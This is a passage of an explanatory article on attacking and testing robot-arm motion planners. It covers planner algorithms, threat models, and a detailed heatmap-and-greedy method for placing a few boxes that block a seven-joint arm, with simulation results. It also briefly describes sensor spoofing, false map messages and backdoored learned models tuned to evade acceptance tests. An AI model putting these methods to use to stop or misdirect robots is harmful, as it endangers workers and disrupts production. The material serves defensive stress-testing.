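# Adversarial Robustness of Robot Motion Planning: Testing and Protecting Robot Arms

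## How a robot arm plans a motion

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motorised joints, with a gripper or tool at the far end. Each independent joint movement counts as one degree of freedom (DoF), and industrial arms usually have six or seven. A motion planner is software that finds a way to move the arm from its current position to a target position without any part of the arm, including the elbow and forearm, hitting something. Adversarial robustness concerns how the planner behaves when someone manipulates the surroundings, or the robot's picture of them, to make it fail.

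Many factory arms do no planning of this kind. A technician uses a handheld controller, the teach pendant, to move the arm to each position and store it, and the arm then replays the stored path repeatedly. IMTS, a manufacturing trade show, describes the method as familiar to most operators and effective for straightforward tasks. It works because engineers design the workspace together with the robot and leave as little as possible to chance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats this practice as the hallmark of classical automation. The arm may still hit a box left in its workspace, but the box cannot cause a planning failure because the arm does no planning.

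It is hard to say how many arms plan their own paths. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, but these totals do not separate arms that replay taught paths from arms that plan. The other evidence is indirect. Robotics & Automation News (2025) describes programming as moving away from detailed motion control and towards descriptions of intent, which leaves software to work out the motion. *Industrial Robot Motion Planning with GPUs* (2025) describes integrating cuRobo, a planner that runs on graphics processors, with an industrial platform from the automation company Vention.

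Learned control seems to be further from the factory floor. IFR's *Position Paper on AI in Robotics* describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as still emerging in industrial settings. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked 324 learned robot-control models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model did much of the grading and experts validated it, so individual scores are rough. Overall, the evidence suggests that planning on the spot is growing but not yet the usual practice, and that it matters most in cells where parts and positions keep changing.

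### From a command to a movement

Suppose an arm must pick a part from a tray and set it in a fixture. A depth camera records the scene, giving a colour and a distance for each pixel. Software turns the recording into a scene model, often a mesh that marks where solid objects are. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, for example, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) captured the workspace of a real seven-joint arm with an off-the-shelf depth camera, reconstructed a collision mesh from the images and planned against that mesh in MoveIt 2, an open-source planning package.

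The command also has to become a goal, meaning a position and orientation for the hand at the tray, or a range of acceptable ones. The planner uses the arm's current posture, the goal and the scene model to compute a path, which is a sequence of postures. A trajectory also sets how fast each joint moves at each moment. Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* that the literature often blurs this distinction. In *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments*, Covic and Lacevic (2026) convert a path into a trajectory by fitting smooth curves to it while keeping every joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Their method then streams the result to the joint controller, which drives the motors.

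These stages run at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, updates its three-dimensional map about twice a second, replans about 10 times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second. A new plan can therefore rely on a map that is half a second old. An arm's rates will differ, but its plans can also rely on an outdated map. The planner also has no independent way to check its model of the scene, so it can route the arm through an object missing from the model, and it treats a phantom object as a real obstacle.

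The safety controller runs alongside this chain as a separate, certified part of the robot that limits or stops motion regardless of what the planner has computed. It typically works from its own inputs, such as an emergency-stop button, a guard door or the measured joint speeds. It can keep a bad plan from hurting someone, but it doesn't help the arm get the part into the fixture, so a safe arm can still go hours without doing its job.

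### Why a small object can block a large arm

A planner does not search the room directly. It searches the configuration space, the space of all joint positions, in which one point is one posture of the whole arm. The obstacles in the room turn into forbidden regions of that space. If $R(q)$ is the volume that the arm fills in posture $q$, and $O$ is the volume that the obstacles fill, then the free space is

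$$C_{\text{free}} = \{\, q : R(q) \cap O = \emptyset \,\}$$

and planning means finding an unbroken curve from the start posture to a goal posture that never leaves $C_{\text{free}}$.

Consider a flat arm with two joints, two links each half a metre long, and a shoulder fixed to a table. Two angles describe every posture, so the configuration space is a flat map with the shoulder angle along one side and the elbow angle along the other. A post five centimetres wide stands on the table, 30 centimetres from the shoulder. The upper link is long enough to hit the post whenever it points that way, whatever the elbow angle. The blocked range is $\arcsin(2.5/30)$, or about 4.8 degrees, on each side of the post's direction. On the map, this range forms a band nearly ten degrees wide that runs the full length of the elbow axis. Two curved tails extend from the band, marking postures where the upper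 link clears the post but the forearm hits it.

For very thin links, the band and tails cover about 3.6 percent of the map, although the post covers only about 0.06 percent of the area that the hand can reach. The shape of the forbidden region matters even more than its size. If the shoulder has an end stop and cannot turn full circle, the band cuts the map in two, and the arm cannot move from one side of the post to the other. If the same post is 90 centimetres out, the upper link can no longer touch it, and the forbidden region shrinks to an island that the arm can get round by folding its elbow.

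Obstacles can also combine to block an arm. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, map the configuration space of a two-joint arm among several obstacles. They find that two round obstacles together block every path to the goal, and that removing either one reopens a path. Real arms have too many joints to map this way, and Soleymanzadeh and colleagues point out that the boundary of the forbidden region then has no simple formula. They also warn that a small change in the room can change the configuration space greatly.

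An arm is harder to attack because it can usually reach its goal in several ways. The two-joint arm can reach most points with its elbow either to the left or to the right. In three dimensions, it takes six numbers to fix the position and orientation of a hand, so an arm with six joints usually has a handful of separate postures for one hand pose. A seventh joint gives it a continuous range of postures, because the elbow can swing while the hand stays still. The arm has still more options when the goal doesn't require an exact hand pose. A gripper can usually pick up a part from slightly different angles, so Tang and colleagues count any posture that puts the hand inside a goal region as a success. To make planning fail, an adversary must therefore block every grasp or route, or make the remaining ones too hard to find in the time available.

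### How three kinds of planner produce motion

Sampling-based planners try random postures and link the collision-free ones into a path. They never need a formula for the forbidden region, only a routine that tests whether a given posture collides. The rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows a tree of postures from the start by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a random posture anywhere in the configuration space.
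2. Find the posture already in the tree that lies nearest to it.
3. Move a short way from that nearest posture towards the random one, checking the motion for collisions.
4. If the motion is clear, add its end point to the tree.

The tree spreads quickly into unexplored space because the postures at its edge are nearest to most random picks. When a branch comes close enough to the goal and connects to it, the planner traces the path back to the start.

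A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) planner does most of its computation before it receives a start and a goal. It samples many random arm postures, discards those in collision, and connects neighbouring postures wherever the straight motion between them is clear. It then connects the start and the goal to this network and searches for a route between them. The planner can reuse the network for many commands as long as the scene doesn't change, but an added object, such as a box, can block motions that were clear when the network was built.

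When either method fails to find a path, it reports the failure to the software that called it. RRT stops searching after a set number of rounds, and *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) lists a timeout as another ordinary stopping rule.

An optimisation-based planner begins with a rough path, perhaps a straight line through configuration space that cuts through obstacles, and improves it numerically. It scores the whole path $\sigma$ with a weighted sum of costs,

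$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_\sigma \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(\sigma),$$

where one cost might penalise jerky motion and another closeness to obstacles, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much each counts. The planner then shifts the path a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the score. CHOMP and TrajOpt are well-known examples. Covic and Lacevic put TrajOpt's computing time at around a tenth of a second and that of cuRobo, which runs many such calculations in parallel, at around a hundredth.

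An optimiser can get stuck because it improves a path in small steps. The path may settle against the wrong side of an obstacle, where every small shift makes the score worse. Orthey and colleagues note that the result can then be an invalid path even though a valid one exists, so somebody has to check the finished path for collisions. Engineers often combine the two methods, using a sampling-based planner to find a route and an optimiser to smooth it.

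A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements. It does not have to build a scene model or plan a complete path first. It takes in the current images, outputs the next movements, and repeats. Such a policy has no built-in step that reports when it cannot find a path. When Tang and colleagues ran two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, in scenes with added obstacles, the arm slowed and hesitated near the obstacle, drifted into contact with it, and finally oscillated or locked up. They describe this from watching the runs and do not count how often each stage occurred. If the policy does not signal failure, an external timer or monitor has to.

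### What it means when no path comes back

RRT and PRM are probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the probability that the planner has failed to find one approaches zero as the number of samples grows. If no path exists, the basic method keeps sampling until something stops it, and it never reports that the task is impossible. Proving that no path exists requires an infeasibility certificate.

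The guarantee that a planner will eventually find a path also sets no limit on how long that takes. Suppose the only route runs through a narrow passage that fills one ten-thousandth of the configuration space. The chance that 10,000 uniform samples all miss it is $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent. After 50,000 samples, the chance is below 1 percent. These figures are optimistic, because a planner usually needs several samples in and around the passage and collision-free motions between them.

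In practice, an attempt counts as failed if the planner does not return a valid path within a set time, called the time budget. The planning success rate is the share of attempts that succeed within that budget, and it means little unless the budget is also reported. Tang and colleagues allowed five seconds and a single attempt. Orthey and colleagues compared planners on 24 problems and allowed up to 300 seconds, depending on the problem. Even so, no planner did best on every problem.

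A motion planner can fail even when no one is attacking it. In one of Tang and colleagues' scenes, which had a single randomly placed box, RRT succeeded in 88.0 percent of 500 runs. The other 12 percent failed without an attack, so a tester who then attacks the planner cannot attribute every failure to the attack.

### Accidental and adversarial failure

A planner can fail by accident because its random samples were unlucky or because an object happened to be in a bad position. An adversary chooses the position deliberately. In the same scene, RRT succeeded 85.1 percent of the time with five boxes at random positions and 0 percent of the time with five boxes of the same size at chosen positions. Average performance in ordinary clutter is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack. Accidental failures also tend to go away, while an adversary can cause the same failure again by putting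 the boxes back.

The results of interference fall into three groups, each needing different measurements and protection. In the simplest, the planner returns no plan and the arm does not move. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which small changes to the surroundings raised the planning failure rate to as much as 95 percent.

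Late motion means that the arm does the job but takes too long, because the planner searched for longer or the route became longer. There is less research on this. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks* studies obstacles that delay a robot's arrival and claims to be the first work to do so, but it covers mobile robots, not arms. Retrying can also turn no motion into late motion. With three boxes at chosen positions in the scene above, RRT succeeded in 31.8 percent of single attempts. If attempts are independent, five tries would produce a path about 85 percent of the time but could take up to 25 seconds of planning. Retrying is therefore a defence only if the production line can tolerate that delay.

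Bad motion is a movement that the planner returns as valid but that nobody would want. It may pass obstacles with little clearance, take a long detour or come close to a singularity, a posture in which the hand cannot move in some direction. When Tang and colleagues put one obstacle in front of their real arm, the planner could still find a path, but only a narrow and awkward one; with three or five obstacles, it found none in time and the arm stopped safely. Bad motion also includes collisions with objects missing from the scene model. Wu and colleagues placed obstacles where the robot's sensors could not see them and drove collision rates up to 90 percent. Bad motion is the hardest of the three to notice from the planner's logs, because they record the plan as a success.

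## Who could interfere with planning, and what harm could follow

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could reach it and what its owner stands to lose. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) offers a draft template for robots that run on ROS 2, the second version of the open-source Robot Operating System. ROS 2 lets the separate programs inside a robot exchange messages. The assessor lists the actors (people and outside systems that interact with the robot), the assets worth defending, and the entry points through which an actor can reach them. Trust boundaries separate the components the owner controls from those the owner does not.

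The University of York's *cobots threat modelling*, guidance on robot arms that work beside people, groups assets under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and puts physical safety under integrity. Moulard and colleagues do the same, and they define availability as the robot responding to commands in a reasonable time. A planning attack clearly threatens availability, but people disagree about how much it threatens physical safety, so a threat model should trace the effects on both.

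Moulard and colleagues score each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then add the five scores. The total can mislead because attacks that do different amounts of damage can get the same total. Reading the robot's configuration and stopping one of its programs from running both score 13, although the first has a damage score of 1 and the second has a damage score of 2. For a robot cell, it is safer to record the harm and the ease of the attack separately.

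The worked example is a factory arm called MARA that picks up parts and sets them down, using MoveIt to plan its motion. Its listed entry points include debug ports, internal wiring, messages, software updates and possible flaws in MoveIt, but not objects on the bench. An assessor who reuses this list for an arm that plans its own paths should add the workspace.

### Four levels of access

The first level is placing objects in the workspace. The adversary needs physical access and a view of the scene, and must know the arm's shape and joint layout and have some idea of the task. Tang and colleagues assume exactly this knowledge and no access to the planner. A planner-in-the-loop attack also needs the victim's planner, or a copy, to run repeatedly. The arm's geometry is rarely secret. For *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues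 learned most of what they needed about an ABB robot from free technical documents. Well-placed objects can stop the planner from producing a plan, delay it or force an awkward plan. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), Ma, Guo and colleagues point out that rearranging objects bypasses digital defences and can keep working after a software update.

Deceiving the sensors takes more skill. The adversary must know what kind of sensor the cell uses, and usually needs a line of sight and special equipment. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on LiDAR, which measures distance with reflected laser light. In these attacks, timed pulses create false objects, shift real ones or hide them. A false object can stop the arm, and a hidden one can lead to a collision. Many of the paper's examples involve cars and drones, and an arm's depth camera may measure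 distance differently, so a tester cannot assume that the same method works on it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physical deception must also still work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting.

An adversary can alter the robot's map or internal messages without being in the building. They need access to the network or to one of the robot's programs, and must know the names and formats of the messages. Moulard and colleagues warn that without ROS 2's optional security features, any program on the network can publish on any channel. The attacker can then add a phantom obstacle, delete a real one, or change a trajectory after the planner has produced it. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* demonstrates the first of these on a real mobile robot, using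 an obstacle that exists only in the robot's map. Filters that look for malicious instructions don't help here, because the planner is carrying out a legitimate command using false information.

Tampering with a learned model usually happens before the robot reaches the factory. The adversary needs access to the training data, the model's weights or a component from a supplier, and must choose a backdoor trigger that will occur in the robot's cell. Liu and colleagues explain that attackers tune these backdoors to preserve normal performance, so an ordinary acceptance test will not reveal them. The unsafe movement may occur months after the tampering and far from where it took place. A classical planner has no learned weights to poison, but the object detector that supplies its scene model often has them.

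These levels can't be ranked from weakest to strongest adversary, because a cleaner can place objects but cannot access the network, while a software supplier may be able to alter a model without ever seeing the cell. Quarta and colleagues consider an insider most likely to carry out an attack that needs physical access.

### From a planning failure to harm

When the arm doesn't move, the first loss is production. Quarta and colleagues quote a vice president of the robot maker FANUC, who said unplanned downtime could cost up to $20,000 in lost profit a minute and $2 million in a single incident. FANUC has reason to stress the cost of downtime, and these are maximum figures, so a small cell will lose far less. Late motion also reduces output, and it may not raise an alarm. If planning adds 2.5 seconds to a 10-second cycle, the cell makes 20 percent fewer parts.

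A planner can also fail between picking a part up and setting it down. The arm then holds the load in mid-air, and in the meantime a suction gripper may lose its grip, a hot part may cool, or an adhesive may set. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes the general point in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks.

Eventually a worker steps in to clear the stoppage. A planning failure may leave the motors powered while the software keeps retrying. Removing the box that caused the failure would then let the next attempt succeed, and the arm could start moving while the worker's hands are still in its path. An interlocked guard door prevents this if everybody uses it. Of the 20 robot users and researchers who answered Quarta and colleagues' survey, 60 percent had needed to customise the standard safety measures, although it is unclear from their answers whether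 the changes weakened protection.

A robot arm can hit an obstacle because the scene model omits it, or because the planner leaves a gap smaller than the model's errors. If the model is accurate to one centimetre and the planned path passes half a centimetre from an obstacle, the software will accept the plan, but the arm may still hit the obstacle.

### Ranking the cases in one cell

One example is MARA, an arm with six joints, a payload of 3 kilograms and joint speeds of up to 90 degrees a second, according to Alias Robotics' *Robotic case study*. At that speed, the robot's hand moves at nearly 0.8 metres a second when it is half a metre from the turning joint. Suppose the arm moves parts from a tray to a fixture while a worker loads trays beside it, with no fence between them. In this setup, a depth camera maps the bench before each move, MoveIt plans the path, and the software retries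 automatically after a failure. The control computer is on the factory network and does not authenticate messages.

The table puts possible injury ahead of damage and damage ahead of lost output. Where the harm is similar, the easier attack comes first.

| Rank | Case | Access needed | Worst likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects stop the arm mid-task, and it restarts while a worker clears them | Physical access to the bench | Injury |
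| 2 | A false message deletes a real object from the scene model | Factory network and message formats | Injury or a broken fixture |
| 3 | Objects leave the arm only a narrow route | Physical access and the arm's geometry | A damaged or dropped part |
| 4 | False messages keep adding phantom obstacles | Factory network and message formats | Lost production, perhaps in several cells |
| 5 | Someone makes the camera report a phantom object | Line of sight and special equipment | Lost production in one cell |
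| 6 | Someone tampers with a learned model | Training data or a supplier | None while the cell uses no learned model |

The order depends on the cell. If the software waited for a person outside the arm's reach to press a restart button, the harm in the first case would drop to lost production. Message authentication would make it much harder to delete objects or add phantom ones. If the owner replaced MoveIt with a learned policy, the last case would need a new assessment.

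### Is a stopped arm a safe arm?

One view is that planning attacks are a problem of availability. A classical planner that finds no path reports failure, and the arm stays where it is, as Tang and colleagues' real arm did. The safety controller gives further protection. On the ABB robot that Quarta and colleagues examined, it is a board made mostly of relays and fixed circuits that users cannot reprogram. On this view, the owner should handle a blocked planner like any other source of downtime, with spare capacity and quick recovery. Adding more safety checks could even increase downtime, since Liu and colleagues warn that relying only on checks just before the robot acts can increase false stops.

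The opposing view is that a stop can do harm and that an adversary can provoke one on purpose. Feng and colleagues describe how deceiving a sensor can create a phantom obstacle and trigger emergency braking, so that the safety response is itself the hazard. Quarta and colleagues describe how repeated tampering with calibration data could keep triggering a robot's stopping procedure until the robot stays stopped. Liu and colleagues report a similar attack on robots controlled by language models, in which the attacker repeatedly triggers the safety rules. They regard a robot that is unavailable at a critical moment as potentially no less serious than one that moves dangerously.

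A blocked machine does not always stop. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) reports that the car forced its way out, and TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* covers the same crash. A robotaxi is a different machine from a factory arm, but the case is evidence against assuming that a machine with no clear route will stop. The learned policies that Tang and colleagues tested also kept moving when blocked, and drifted into contact.

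Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the cell: whether the arm is holding anything when planning fails, who clears the stoppage, and whether the control software reports the failure. The availability view is right for a fenced arm that plans the whole job before it picks anything up, but wrong for the unfenced cell in the example.

It also leaves out the plans that survive an attack, because in those cases nothing stops. Tang and colleagues found that as they added obstacles, the remaining paths tended to have less clearance and run closer to singularities. Ma and colleagues add that individually safe steps can combine into unsafe behaviour. For example, an arm might follow a valid path into a posture that the next plan cannot get it out of. This is a good reason to measure the quality of surviving plans, but it does not yet prove that they cause more harm than stoppages. Tang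 and colleagues measured these margins in classical plans and report no resulting injuries or damage.

### Why not just break the robot?

Anyone who can put a box beside an arm can also press the emergency stop, cut a cable or break the camera. These are easier ways for a vandal to stop one arm once, and locks and supervision will do more to prevent them than a better planner. There are four replies to this objection, some more convincing than others.

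The first reason an attacker might use boxes is concealment. A few small boxes can pass for untidiness in a way that a cut cable can't, and the planner's log records only a timeout. But the best positions for the boxes may be in mid-air, and a box on a bracket looks much less like clutter. Tang and colleagues mounted theirs rigidly in the test on a real arm.

An attacker could use one analysis against many robots of the same model. Tang and colleagues' method takes about 20 minutes of computing for each robot model and then about a second for each new task. However, someone would still have to carry boxes into every cell, so the attack would be much easier to scale with false obstacles sent over a network.

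Remote access is a realistic concern. Quarta and colleagues found 28 robots exposed to the internet in search-engine data, and 76 percent of the respondents to their small survey had never had a professional security assessment. Those figures are almost a decade old. An intruder who controls the whole robot doesn't need to attack the planner, because they can order the robot to stop. Attacks on the planner matter most when the intruder controls only something that feeds it data, such as a camera or another company's object tracker.

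A final argument is that the owner gains from testing even without an adversary, because ordinary clutter can cause the same failure. The evidence for this is mixed. Tang and colleagues needed on average between 39 and 93 randomly placed five-centimetre boxes to block their simulated arm completely, which suggests that small clutter rarely stops an arm outright. A misplaced pallet could have a different effect, which tests with small boxes don't measure.

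### What is on record

None of these surveys, news reports or laboratory studies describes an attack on the motion planner of a working industrial arm. One may still have happened unnoticed, because a blocked planner looks like an ordinary timeout, which a factory might never investigate.

The closest public parallel comes from driverless cars, which an activist group in San Francisco immobilised in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods. KQED reported dozens of incidents over a few months, and a car would stay frozen until someone removed the cone. Fortune (2023) described how the method spread through a video that presented it as something anyone could do. The protesters needed no knowledge of the software. A stationary machine can still be a hazard to others, and the protesters themselves complained that the cars already blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

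The documented compromises of industrial arms took place in laboratories. Quarta and colleagues took complete remote control of an ABB robot's control computers. They reported the flaws to ABB, and most now have fixes. An attacker who controls those computers also controls path planning, but the team's five classes of attack don't include false obstacles. Experience of attacks on robots in general also seems limited. According to a forum summary of *Robot cybersecurity, a review*, 9 percent of respondents from the ROS community had witnessed a cyberattack, compared with about 27 percent among users of PX4, an autopilot for drones.

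Recent research has concentrated on other parts of the robot. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies up to August 2026, and a study can count under more than one heading. Of the attack studies, 29 target cameras and other sensors, while only 5 directly target execution and availability. 6 target the robot's messaging and network software, and 4 target its record of the state of the world, which includes the map that a planner uses. *SoK* (2026), another review of robot security, likewise finds comparatively little evidence on the systems that support a robot.

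Defences are distributed differently, with 18 of the 61 protecting execution and availability and only 2 protecting messaging and networks. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure research attention, not the likelihood of an attack. Their collection also centres on robots that use large learned models, so it leaves out most work on classical planners. Eight of the defences involve the robot's record of the world, twice the number of attacks that do. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because researchers more often use that record to check whether an action is safe than study how someone could falsify it.

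## Testing whether placed obstacles can block an arm

An obstacle attack adds obstacles to a scene so that planning fails or gets worse. The owner of a robot cell can use one as a stress test by adding a few boxes, running the planner many times, and recording how far the success rate falls. The owner can place the boxes at random to measure the effect of ordinary clutter, or choose their positions carefully to get closer to the worst case.

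Choosing the positions is the hard part. With 1,000 possible positions, there are more than 8 trillion ways to place five boxes, too many to try. Researchers have used two shortcuts. A planner-in-the-loop attack repeatedly runs the victim's planner, or a copy of it, and keeps the positions that make it perform worst. A planner-agnostic attack computes the positions from the robot's geometry and the scene, without running a planner.

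### Attacks that run the planner

Wu, Pierazzi, Du and Brandão introduced two attacks on motion planners in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (2024; abstract in the *RAI and Robotics* publication list of the research group Civic and Responsible AI). A planner-failure attack changes the surroundings so that the planner finds no path. A blindspot attack exploits blind spots in the robot's sensing, so that the planner returns a path it treats as clear but that hits a hidden object. They reported a 95 percent failure rate and a 90 percent collision rate on problems generated by a benchmark tool, so these rates don't measure how often the attacks would work in a factory.

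*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes an attack on a flat map, where the search loop is easiest to follow. The attack software first computes the robot's normal route with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route across a grid. It then puts an obstacle at each step of that route in turn, runs A* again, and keeps the position that makes the new route longest. In a simulated warehouse, this delayed the robot by 36 percent on average. On a real four-legged robot, the delay ranged from almost nothing at a turn to about ten seconds in a tunnel.

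The same search is much slower for an arm. The planner takes longer to return a result and can return different results for the same request, and several boxes can block an arm together when none would alone. When Tang and colleagues ran Wu and colleagues' attack for comparison, each new task took about 20 minutes of computing. A version that queried PRM*, a refinement of the probabilistic roadmap, took more than an hour.

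Tang and colleagues also object that a real adversary could rarely run the victim's planner, but their own results weaken this objection. Wu and colleagues' attack searches with RRT, and Tang and colleagues built adapted versions that search with PRM* or with BKPIECE, the third planner in their tests. With five boxes, searching with the victim's own planner instead of RRT lowered the success rate by only 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points. The adapted versions also allow for a range of acceptable grasps, which may explain even this small gain. An adversary could apparently get most of the effect with any open-source planner and a model of the arm, and the objection doesn't apply to an owner testing a cell, who can run the real planner.

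### Blocking every acceptable grasp

Wu and colleagues' attack aims at an exact hand pose, and an attack can block one pose while leaving the task easy. For the goal region $\mathcal{G}$ that Tang and colleagues use instead, the arm postures that reach it form the set

$$Q_{\mathcal{G}} = \{\, q : \mathrm{FK}(q) \in \mathcal{G} \,\}$$

where FK, short for forward kinematics, is the calculation that turns joint positions into a hand pose. The attack succeeds if no collision-free path leads from the starting posture to any posture in this set. The experiments use a weaker measure, because they record only whether a planner found a path in time.

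The adversary may add a fixed number of boxes of limited size, but must keep them away from the start and the goal. Without the distance rule, the best attack would be to put a box on top of the part, which would not test planning.

### Mapping where the arm tends to be

Tang and colleagues' planner-agnostic attack begins with a heatmap of the space that the arm tends to occupy. They build it as follows:

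1. Divide the workspace into small cubes, called voxels, that measure two centimetres along each edge, and set the heat of each to zero.
2. Pick a random arm posture, and discard it if the arm hits itself or anything in the scene.
3. Give the posture a weight, which is higher if the posture is far from singularities and far from obstacles.
4. Add that weight to every free voxel that any part of the arm fills.
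5. Continue until 15,000 postures have contributed.

If $B(q)$ is the set of voxels that the arm fills in posture $q$, and $w(q)$ is the weight of that posture, the heat of voxel $v$ is

$$H(v) = \sum_{q \,:\, v \in B(q)} w(q).$$

A voxel is hot if the arm fills it in many comfortable postures. Tang and colleagues reason that planners favour such postures, so boxes in hot places should push the arm into awkward ones. Basic RRT picks postures at random, so it has no such preference, although open areas do contain more of them. Tang and colleagues report no run with the weights switched off, so it is unclear how much the weights help.

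They describe the heatmap as showing the density of feasible trajectories, but they build it from single postures. They don't check that the arm can move from one posture to another, or that a posture lies on the way to the goal. A narrow gap that every path must use could therefore be cold on the heatmap, because the arm fills it in only a few postures. The sample is also coarse. In seven dimensions, 15,000 postures correspond to a grid with only about four positions per joint. That may be enough to show which parts of the room the arm usually fills, but it can easily miss a narrow passage.

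### Choosing the boxes

The attack then looks for the set of boxes that covers the most heat. If $U(c)$ is the set of voxels inside a box centred at $c$, it solves

$$\max_{C} \sum_{v \,\in\, \bigcup_{c \in C} U(c)} H(v) \quad \text{with } |C| \le M,$$

where $M$ is the largest number of boxes allowed. The union matters because it counts a voxel only once, even if two boxes overlap there. Box centres must lie within 30 centimetres of a line from the start to the goal, and at least five centimetres from each other.

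No known method finds the best set of boxes quickly in every case, so the attack uses a greedy rule. It picks the box that covers the most heat, excludes the heat under that box, and repeats. Suppose three candidate boxes sit in a row, and the adversary may place two.

| Patch of space | Heat | Boxes that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 4 | A and B |
| 3 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 4 | B and C |
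| 5 | 6 | C |

Box B covers 11 units of heat, while A and C cover 10 each, so the greedy rule picks B first. Adding A then gains only 6 units, because B already covers patch 2, and the total is 17. The best pair, A and C, covers 20, so the greedy rule reaches 85 percent of the best possible total.

Coverage is submodular, which means that a box never adds more coverage when other boxes are already in place than it would alone. For such problems, a well-known theorem guarantees that the greedy rule reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result. Tang and colleagues cite this guarantee for their method.

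However, the theorem applies when the only limit is the number of boxes, and its guarantee can fail once the spacing rule is added. Suppose B is too close to both A and C, but A and C are far enough from each other. Once the greedy rule picks B, it can't add A or C, so the total stays at 11 units, or 55 percent of the 20 that A and C would have covered.

The guarantee is also about how much heat the boxes cover, which is only a proxy for blocking the arm. If every path to the goal goes through a cold gap, one box in that gap would block the arm completely, yet the greedy rule would rank that box last. Only tests with a planner can show whether the proxy works.

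### Results in simulation

Tang and colleagues simulated a Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with seven joints, at a cluttered table. They made five scenes with *MotionBenchMaker* (2022), a tool that generates motion planning problems, and reported figures for three. The boxes were cubes with five-centimetre edges, and their centres stayed at least ten centimetres from the start and the goal. The planners were RRT, PRM* and BKPIECE, which grows one tree of postures from the start and another from the goal. The team ran each combination of scene, planner, attack and number of boxes 500 times, with one five-second planning attempt per run.

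The table gives the planning success rate in percent with one, three and five boxes.

| Scene and planner | Random positions | Wu and colleagues' attack | Tang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, RRT | 88.0 / 87.0 / 85.1 | 89.2 / 76.4 / 53.0 | 79.6 / 31.8 / 0 |
| 1, PRM* | 81.0 / 79.4 / 82.2 | 80.2 / 82.2 / 75.2 | 80.6 / 38.6 / 0 |
| 1, BKPIECE | 77.0 / 77.2 / 79.4 | 72.4 / 67.8 / 52.8 | 66.4 / 22.4 / 0 |
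| 2, RRT | 84.8 / 84.2 / 84.4 | 78.2 / 69.2 / 48.6 | 70.6 / 59.2 / 0 |
| 2, PRM* | 78.0 / 79.8 / 74.6 | 73.8 / 67.2 / 49.0 | 74.6 / 60.8 / 0 |
| 2, BKPIECE | 75.4 / 75.0 / 73.2 | 66.0 / 53.4 / 39.8 | 61.8 / 37.0 / 0 |
| 3, RRT | 95.4 / 94.4 / 94.4 | 92.4 / 78.8 / 54.2 | 83.2 / 65.0 / 0 |
| 3, PRM* | 98.4 / 98.8 / 99.0 | 98.8 / 86.2 / 59.6 | 71.2 / 47.4 / 0 |
| 3, BKPIECE | 95.8 / 92.0 / 93.4 | 94.0 / 69.6 / 41.6 | 80.6 / 55.2 / 0 |

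Placing one box has a modest effect. Each comparison used 500 runs with the chosen box and 500 with a random one, so a gap of less than about five percentage points could be chance. In two of the nine settings, the chosen box did not beat a random one by that much. With three boxes, the chosen positions clearly beat random ones in every setting, but every planner still succeeded in at least a fifth of its attempts. With five boxes, no planner succeeded in any setting.

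Tang and colleagues also counted how many boxes it took to reduce success to zero. Depending on the setting, their attack needed 4.1 to 4.9 boxes on average, Wu and colleagues' attack needed 9.3 to 18.4, and random placement needed 39 to 93.

Five of these cubes have a combined volume of less than two-thirds of a litre, but they can stop an arm because it cannot fit through a gap narrower than its own links. If a link is ten centimetres thick, five cubes in a row, with gaps slightly narrower than that between them, make a barrier about 65 centimetres long. The spacing rule also allows cubes to touch, so the attack can build a solid wall where that covers more heat.

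Searching for obstacle positions is not always better than drawing them at random. Baughan, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Test Generation for Robotic Motion Planning Algorithms*, tested an A* planner by varying two rectangular obstacles in a small two-dimensional world. They planted five programming errors in the planner, then compared an evolutionary search for difficult layouts with random layouts. Both methods found every error, and the random layouts usually found them a little faster. The errors were so easy to trigger that a few dozen random layouts almost always exposed them. Layouts that block a seven-joint arm with five small boxes seem to be much rarer. An assessor can therefore use random scenes to look for faulty software, but needs to search for positions to estimate the worst case.

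### How much the zeros prove

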